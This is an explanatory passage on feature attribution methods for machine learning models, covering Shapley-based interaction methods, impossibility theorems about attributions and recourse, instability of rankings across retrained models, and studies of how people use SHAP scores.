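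Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They used the coefficients to predict the model's output on 10,000 random masks per input and measured faithfulness as the R² of these predictions. SPEX did up to 20 per cent better than methods that give one score per variable. In one example, the answer to a question depended on three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important group of three.

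Another example changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found that both occurrences had a negative joint effect with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, and replacing those four words together could test it.

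### ProxySPEX and the comparison with single scores

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs to about a tenth with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group had a large Fourier coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one member usually did too. In 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, more than 80 per cent of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. Boosted trees learn this pattern easily, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on random masks and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

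A few AND effects would be enough to produce the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues observed, so the pattern does not mean that dividends are hierarchical. If the output is 1 only when a, b and c are all present, the triple is the only group with a non-zero dividend, but all eight Fourier coefficients, including those of the single variables and pairs, have size 1/8.

ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful on average than LASSO, the penalised linear regression from the leukaemia example, which here gives each variable one score. With 100 inputs, each method had between about 1,300 and 5,300 model runs. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after LASSO had stopped.

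LASSO is a fairer comparison than SHAP, because Shapley values are not the best linear predictor for random masks. SHAP had a negative R² in the earlier tests, meaning that its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. In the three-variable example, adding up the Shapley values of the present variables gives an R² of 0.24 across the eight coalitions, while the best linear fit, whose slopes are the Banzhaf values, gives 0.70. Much of SHAP's disadvantage in such a test can therefore come from its weights rather than from missing interactions.

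A random mask hides each word with probability 1/2, so for a review of 400 words, nearly every mask hides between 170 and 230 of them. A high R² therefore shows that the method predicts the model's response to badly damaged text. It is much weaker evidence that the method predicts the effect of removing two or three words from the full review.

Still, the results partly support the sparsity hypothesis. A second team, using a different transform and much longer inputs, found that a short list of effects predicted new outputs better than single-variable scores did. The support is weaker where the boosted trees fit badly. Butler and colleagues showed in simulations that these trees do poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Thies and colleagues, whose ProxySHAP had lower errors, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which can differ from the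 model's.

Butler and colleagues also used the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B as players. They set the output of absent heads to zero and measured accuracy on history questions. Removing heads chosen with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than removing heads chosen with LASSO. The joint effects here are between parts of the network, but they still don't show what each head computes.

### Changing only the format of a prompt

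If interactions are concepts, they should persist when a prompt's wording changes only from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested this on 50 open-source language models. They put each multiple-choice question from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks into five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The players were the words of the question and its options, while the template stayed in place.

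For every interaction that was large under at least one of two templates, they compared its effects p and q:

2|p − q|/(|p| + |q|).

The result is 0 if the effects are equal and 2 if they have opposite signs. The averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average corresponds to an interaction about four and a half times as large under one template as under the other.

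When the model's answer changed between templates, about half of the large interactions changed sign. Only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.624 to 0.608, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059.

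Qin and colleagues present this as hidden instability in the models. It also weakens the claim that interactions are concepts, since a concept that depends on capital letters in the template is not very useful. It does not contradict sparsity, because a model can have a few large effects under each template even if those effects differ between templates.

Fine-tuned models scored lower than base models, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series. Worked examples in the prompt also lowered the scores. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, were less stable than ordinary ones. The improvements came mostly from interactions among few words, while interactions among many words remained unstable.

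At least part of that last difference could come from how dividends are calculated. Suppose a new template shifts the output for each masked prompt by a small, independent amount. The dividend of a six-word group combines 64 outputs, so it typically shifts eight times as much as a single output, compared with 1.4 times for the dividend of a single word. The results for small groups are therefore more reliable evidence about the models.

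### Five components of an agent

With five players, an analyst can measure every coalition without assuming sparsity. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) did this for an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps. The players were five additions to the basic model: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. A coalition's value was the agent's score, which was word overlap with the right answer (F₁) on HotpotQA and accuracy on GSM8K.

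| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten repeated runs, compared with 0.177 for all five components together. On GSM8K, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which reached an accuracy of 0.43, while all five reached 0.24. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is, so the repeated runs on HotpotQA are the stronger evidence.

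Interactions explained little of the variance in the HotpotQA scores. A regression with one effect per component explained 91.6 per cent of the variance across the 32 combinations, and adding all ten pairs raised this to 93.7 per cent. But when Liu predicted each combination from the other 31, adding the pairs lowered the R² from 0.872 to 0.748, because the larger model was fitting noise.

Liu nevertheless reports a three-way dividend of 0.175, about as large as the Shapley value of tool use. The abstract attributes it to tool use, self-reflection and retrieval, but retrieval is not among the five components the paper defines. The abbreviations suggest that the third component is reflection and the second is structured reasoning. In the first run, adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. Adding both lowered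 it only to 0.271. The large positive dividend therefore reflects two additions that did less harm together than either did alone.

Even that description is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the dividend runs from 0.004 to 0.352. Liu calls the finding exploratory. The score for a single combination typically varied by about 0.04 between runs. A three-way dividend combines eight scores, so independent errors of that size would give it a standard deviation of about 0.11.

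The interactions also changed with the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by the same amount, from 0.369 to 0.441, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model's result comes from a single run, but a developer who relied on the smaller model's results might leave out a component that helps the larger one.

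## What attributions reveal about a model's behaviour

A Shapley score is an input's share of the gap between the model's output and its baseline output. It does not measure how the output responds when that input changes a little and the others stay the same, though people often use attributions to predict this. An applicant with a positive score for income may hope that a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

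An input's score can disagree with the effect of changing that input, even when the model has only one variable. Kumar and colleagues' curve, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², gave a misleading positive score at its peak, x = 1, where any change in x lowers the output. Inputs of 0 and 2 both score +1, but a small increase in x raises the output at 0 and lowers it at 2. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether to raise or lower x to increase the output.

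### A theorem about small changes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a class of methods meeting two conditions, completeness and linearity, has this problem. Completeness is a form of the efficiency axiom that requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity is narrower than the additivity axiom because it applies only to models that add up one function per variable. It requires each variable's score to be the same as if its own function were the whole model. Together, the conditions allow only one set of scores for such a model, its marginal Shapley values. Integrated Gradients and the most common form of SHAP satisfy both conditions.

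The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the variable outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, and one training record there is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks built from the common ReLU units can do this if they are large enough. Linear models cannot, so the theorem does not apply to them.

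Suppose a user applies any rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls as the variable increases near the input. The rule has a lowest probability of being correct over all models with a given rising behaviour, and another over all models with a given falling behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin toss already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

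The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts them far from it until their scores match. In a one-variable example with an input of 1 and a single baseline of 3, the score is f(1) − f(3). Between 0.5 and 1.5, the rising model outputs x and the falling model outputs 2 − x. Both then continue in a straight line to the same value at 3, so their scores are equal.

| Model | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 3 | Score |
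|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Falling | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising, with a different value at 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | −4 |

The first two models have the same score, so any rule based only on the score has to treat them alike. If the rule answers "rising" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. The third model behaves like the first near the input but has a very different score. When the baseline is a whole dataset, the same adjustment changes the average output. The argument still holds when there are other variables, because the constructed models can ignore them.

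The theorem's coverage of a SHAP method depends on how that method treats absent variables. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their appendix that single-baseline and marginal scores satisfy linearity, but conditional scores generally do not. For the model f = x₁ with two correlated inputs, the conditional scores were 0.6 and 0.4, while linearity requires 1 and 0. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can also violate linearity, because it estimates an absent variable from training records that match the input on earlier splits. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional scores but leave it to future work. Their proof already applies when the variables are independent, because the conditional and marginal scores are then equal.

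### From worst cases to trained networks

The theorem shows that every rule fails on at least one model in a rich class, but it does not show that training is likely to produce such a model.

An adversary could produce one deliberately, though. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations made the models look fair. The proof uses the same manoeuvre, but here the analyst does not know about it.

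Bilodeau and colleagues address ordinary models by considering the average case for functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1 and conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. Without it, the result can fail. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, the score is 0.19a − 0.1 and the slope is 2a − 1, and their signs differ for only about 1 per cent of the models. Because this baseline is so close to the input, the score measures a small change, which is what the user wanted.

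They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approval and the age of abalone, and on three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random seeds and explained the outputs for 20 test inputs. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input and changed one variable by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction.

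The first task was recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better outcome. The question was whether the output was higher on average after increasing the variable than after decreasing it, and the rule predicted that it was if the score was above a threshold. The second task was to detect whether the model was sensitive to a variable it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues counted a variable as influential if changing it made the output vary more than in 80 per cent of comparison cases, and the rule used the size of the score. They repeated both tasks with 40 thresholds.

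SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Three local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On images, no method was much better than guessing.

Some of SHAP's poor performance on the recourse task comes from the rule used to interpret its scores. In a linear model, a variable's score changes sign at the variable's average but its slope does not, so the score has the opposite sign to the slope for every input below the average. In the earlier example of credit inquiries, an applicant with one inquiry scores −0.3 and an applicant with three scores +0.3, although another inquiry would raise the risk for both. A rule that uses only the sign would be right about half the time here, even though dividing the score by the distance from the average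 gives the exact coefficient.

This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each variable's minimum. When the baseline is the minimum, no input is below it, so the score has the same sign as the average slope between the baseline and the input. The theorem covers rules that take the input's position into account, but the experiments did not test any.

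### Gradients and direct queries

If a model has a well-defined slope at the input, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, whatever the model does elsewhere. Complete and linear scores don't guarantee this, because the construction in the proof works for a neighbourhood of any size.

Bilodeau and colleagues claim more than this in their formal comparison. They state that the same neighbourhood size works for every differentiable model, but in their proof they choose the size separately for each model. A model can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it, so the gradient can also fail for a change of fixed size. Kumar and colleagues' curve has a slope of zero at x = 1, yet moving x by 1 in either direction lowers the output by 1.

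Changing the input and running the model is more reliable. Suppose an auditor knows that the output never changes by more than a pixel's value does, and wants to find out whether raising the pixel by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. An effect that large would show up across a range of pixel values at least 0.01 wide, so five evenly spaced runs are enough to detect it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

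Most applicants ask about far fewer changes than that, and the lender can check each one by running the model once on the altered application. The Shapley value gives the same answer if the altered application is the baseline and only one variable differs.

None of these results shows that the scores are wrong as shares of a gap. Dividing a gap requires completeness, which also makes the scores depend on what the model does far from the input. The rising and falling models have the same score because the gap to explain is 1 in both.

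The average output may be a strange baseline for Shapley values, since Kumar and colleagues note that there may be no possible record that produces it. Researchers also use Shapley values to judge what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and co-authors took values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. But a value near zero can also result from effects that cancel each other out, as with exclusive-or.

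### Recourse against robustness

Other attribution methods also have problems with recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) consider any method that gives each variable a number, whether or not the numbers add up to a particular total. They treat the numbers as a direction in which to change the input. A method is recourse sensitive if the numbers point towards a feasible change that would achieve what the user needs, whenever such a change exists. It is robust if the numbers vary continuously with the input, so that very similar people get similar explanations.

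Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any way of measuring what the user gains from a new output, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. In one of their examples, a website checks profile pictures by computing the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background, and accepts the picture if the result is large enough.

A one-variable version shows where the conflict comes from. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose the website requires x² to be at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1. If x is 0.1, the user can reach 1 by making the person lighter, but making the person darker only brings x down to −0.9, which is not enough, so the score must be positive. If x is −0.1, the score must be negative for the same reason. A continuous score would therefore have to be zero at x = 0. But at x = 0 the user can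 meet the requirement by going in either direction, and a score of zero indicates neither.

This theorem covers more methods than Bilodeau and colleagues' does, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that every method must fail for some inputs to some models, while theirs applies at any input that meets the assumptions. It also covers counterfactual explanations that look for the smallest sufficient change. These always provide recourse if any is available, so in cases like the profile picture, a small change in the input must sometimes change the explanation abruptly.

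For someone seeking recourse, continuity seems the easier property to give up. Two users with nearly identical pictures may receive opposite advice, but the advice works for both. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest letting a method return several attributions, so the user at x = 0 would learn that both directions work. For some models, including linear ones, a method can have both properties.

### Rankings that change after retraining

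Retraining a model can also change the scores for the same input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different variables. If two variables carry much the same information, the model may rely more on the first after one training run and more on the second after the next.

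The independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) present this as an impossibility theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They prove that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the scores of the model it describes, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of variables. (The efficiency property of Shapley values is also called completeness, but it is unrelated.) The scores are global, typically the average size of a variable's SHAP values across a dataset.

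The main assumption is that for any two variables in a correlated group, the first ranks higher in some of the retrained models and the second ranks higher in others. Any fixed ranking that puts one of them first therefore will not match some of the models. This conclusion nearly restates the assumption, so the important question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which can only confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

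The derivation of the main assumption applies to variables that are interchangeable in the data, when training involves randomness and favours neither. Correlation alone is not enough. In loan data from LendingClub, a person's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was the same in every retrained model because age mattered about three times as much. In medical data on breast tumours, two measurements of size had a correlation of 0.98 and were about equally important, and their order differed in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models.

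The theory also predicts how unequal the scores of such variables will be, but much less successfully. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the model will use the favoured variable 5.26 times as often as the other. In simulations, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep.

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined every pair of variables with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one of these pairs, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which variable ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 variables.

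The survey shows that when there are many variables, a complete ranking is likely to change when the model is retrained. It does not support the preprint's opening claim that the most important variable changes in 68 per cent of the datasets, because one pair of variables is enough for a dataset to be counted, and both may be unimportant.

Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. They put the chance of detecting one at 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another. But a small sample can also exaggerate instability. If the true rate of disagreement for a pair is 5 per cent, at least 3 of the 20 models will still disagree with the majority about 7.5 per cent of the time. In a dataset with dozens of such pairs, at least one would probably cross the threshold by chance.

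In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, 6,602 applicants were declined. For 43.2 per cent of them, the main reason for the decision depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. This makes decline letters from different months harder to compare, but each letter can still be accurate about the model that produced the decision.

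The problem also affects methods that don't use Shapley values. On the tumour data, 91 per cent of all pairs of variables were unstable with permutation tests, compared with 41 per cent with TreeSHAP.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two variables cannot be separated. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which variables matter in general, but less suitable for a declined applicant, whose letter has to explain the one model used for the decision.

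The evidence that averaging only a few models reduces disagreement is also mixed. For the two tumour measurements, the rate of disagreement was 44.8 per cent with single models, 45.2 per cent with averages of ten and 29.8 per cent with averages of 25. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but there were only 50 models, so presumably every average used the same ones.

### Logical relevance

Another objection concerns variables that are irrelevant to the model's decision. Caraker and colleagues credit Huang and Marques-Silva with showing that SHAP can rank variables wrongly, even when the inputs and output are all binary. They judge the ranking against a logical definition of relevance. A set of input values guarantees the output if changing the other inputs cannot change it. A variable is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed.

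Suppose a bank approves applicants with a guarantor if they have a job or savings. It approves applicants without a guarantor only if they have no existing debts. One applicant has a guarantor, a job, savings and debts, and the bank approves the loan. The guarantor together with either the job or the savings is enough for approval. The debts are irrelevant, because no minimal set of facts that guarantees approval includes them.

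The first column of scores below uses the average output as the value function, with all 16 combinations of inputs equally likely. In the second column, a coalition is worth 1 if the values of its inputs guarantee approval and 0 otherwise.

| Variable | Relevant | Score from average output | Score from guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | yes | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Job | yes | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Savings | yes | 1/12 | 1/6 |
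| Debts | no | −1/8 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3/8 | 1 |

With the average output, the irrelevant debts have a larger score than the job or the savings. The calculation is correct. If the bank did not yet know about the guarantor, learning about the debts would make approval less likely, and the Shapley value includes such situations in its average. But an applicant who wants to know what secured the loan would be puzzled to see the debts in the list.

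The ranking can be worse if the output is a category with a number attached. Suppose a model assigns grade 3 to everyone with collateral. Without collateral, existing customers get grade 4 and new customers get grade 0. For an existing customer with collateral, the collateral alone guarantees the grade, but it scores zero and being an existing customer scores 1/2. Collateral raises the average grade from 2.5 to 3 if it is known first and lowers it from 3.5 to 3 if it is known second, so its contributions cancel. In this case the analyst can fix the problem by explaining whether the grade is 3, rather than the grade itself. Collateral then scores 1/2 and being an existing customer scores zero.

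The guarantee-based value function solves the problem for both examples without changing Shapley's formula. If adding a variable turns a coalition into a guarantee, some minimal guarantee contains that variable, so it is relevant. An irrelevant variable therefore never turns a coalition into a guarantee, which makes it a null player with a score of zero. Every relevant variable gets a positive score.

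To establish a guarantee, however, the analyst has to rule out every exception, including combinations of inputs that never occur. When the output is a continuous number, usually only the complete input guarantees its exact value, so in a linear model where every variable affects the output, all the variables would get the same score. The method works much better for decisions with a few possible outcomes, such as approval or refusal, than for predicted amounts.

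### How people use the scores

Kumar and colleagues draw on several studies from 2018 to 2020 of how people use explanations. In one of them, Kaur and co-authors observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many misunderstood what the SHAP analysis represented but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

Passi and Jackson spent time with a corporate data science team and saw how easily a list of a model's most important variables can confirm what people already believe. Managers judged a model useful because some of these variables matched their business intuition. When other variables looked odd, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math" and can find things that people do not fully understand. Given both responses, almost any list of scores would have counted in the model's favour.

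Understanding a model may not help people catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors found that people who could see a simple model with few variables were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. That experiment did not involve Shapley values, but Weerts and co-authors tested SHAP explanations and found no evidence that they helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. This is not surprising, since the scores do not show whether the model is right.

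Kumar and colleagues suggest testing explanations against the specific questions data scientists have, such as whether a variable was processed incorrectly, or whether the model would be more accurate without it. They accept that Shapley values might prompt someone to investigate such questions, but doubt that the values answer them directly. A data scientist can find out whether a variable improves accuracy, for instance, by retraining the model without it and comparing the results.
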